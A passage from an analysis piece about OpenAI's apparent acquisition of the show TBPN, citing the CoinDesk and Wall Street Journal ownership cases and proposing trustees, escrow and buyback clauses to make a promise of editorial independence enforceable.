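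Bullish, the owner of a cryptocurrency exchange, bought CoinDesk a year later. It promised to preserve the site's independence and set up an editorial committee under Matt Murray, a former editor of the Wall Street Journal. In December 2024 Bullish had CoinDesk take down an article about Justin Sun, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, after his representatives complained. Several of CoinDesk's senior editors left soon afterwards.

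The article was about a prominent person in Bullish's industry, not Bullish itself, so a disclosure note about the owner wouldn't have warned readers. OpenAI has far more such relationships, with investors, suppliers and large customers. If it ever pressures TBPN, the pressure may be over coverage of one of those companies rather than of OpenAI itself.

CoinDesk's committee also didn't keep the article online. Something similar had happened at Murray's old newspaper, the Wall Street Journal. When Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought the paper's publisher in 2007, it agreed that a special committee would have to approve the removal of the top editor. A few months later the editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure from the new owners. The committee could block a dismissal but not a resignation, and it found out too late to do anything.

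### How to make a promise of independence enforceable

OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the wording of the independence clause. OpenAI could easily publish it, and viewers could then see whether it covers, for example, deleting old episodes or cutting the budget. Critics could also check the company's behaviour against the exact wording.

A contract also needs somebody willing to enforce it. The people most likely to have that right are Coogan and Hays, who sold the show to OpenAI and now work there. If they received part of the price in OpenAI shares, as sellers of start-ups often do, they would also lose money if enforcing the contract damaged the company. An outside trustee could have the right to sue OpenAI on the show's behalf. The trustee would have to give approval before OpenAI could dismiss a host, and would need to interview any host who resigned, to avoid repeating what happened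 at the Wall Street Journal.

The trustee would also need to control some money. OpenAI could put five years of TBPN's costs into a separate account that OpenAI couldn't draw on or close. If the show costs $10 million a year to run, that would be $50 million, well under the reported purchase price. Alternatively, the hosts could keep selling advertisements, to have some income of their own if they fell out with OpenAI.

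The contract could also let the founders buy the show back for a token sum if OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI would then risk losing an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars if it suppressed one embarrassing interview. Founders do sometimes recover what they sold. Axios mentions that the gambling company Penn Entertainment sold Barstool Sports back to its founder.

Other changes would not need a trustee. OpenAI could have TBPN report to someone other than Lehane and stop using its hosts for marketing. TBPN could say on air that OpenAI owns it whenever it discusses OpenAI or a competitor. It could also keep a public list of every recording it removes, with the reason and the name of whoever requested the removal. Other journalists had to investigate before CoinDesk's readers learned why the article about Sun had been removed.

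TBPN's hosts liked the industry before OpenAI paid them, so this would not make the programme sceptical, but it would protect the hosts if they changed their minds.
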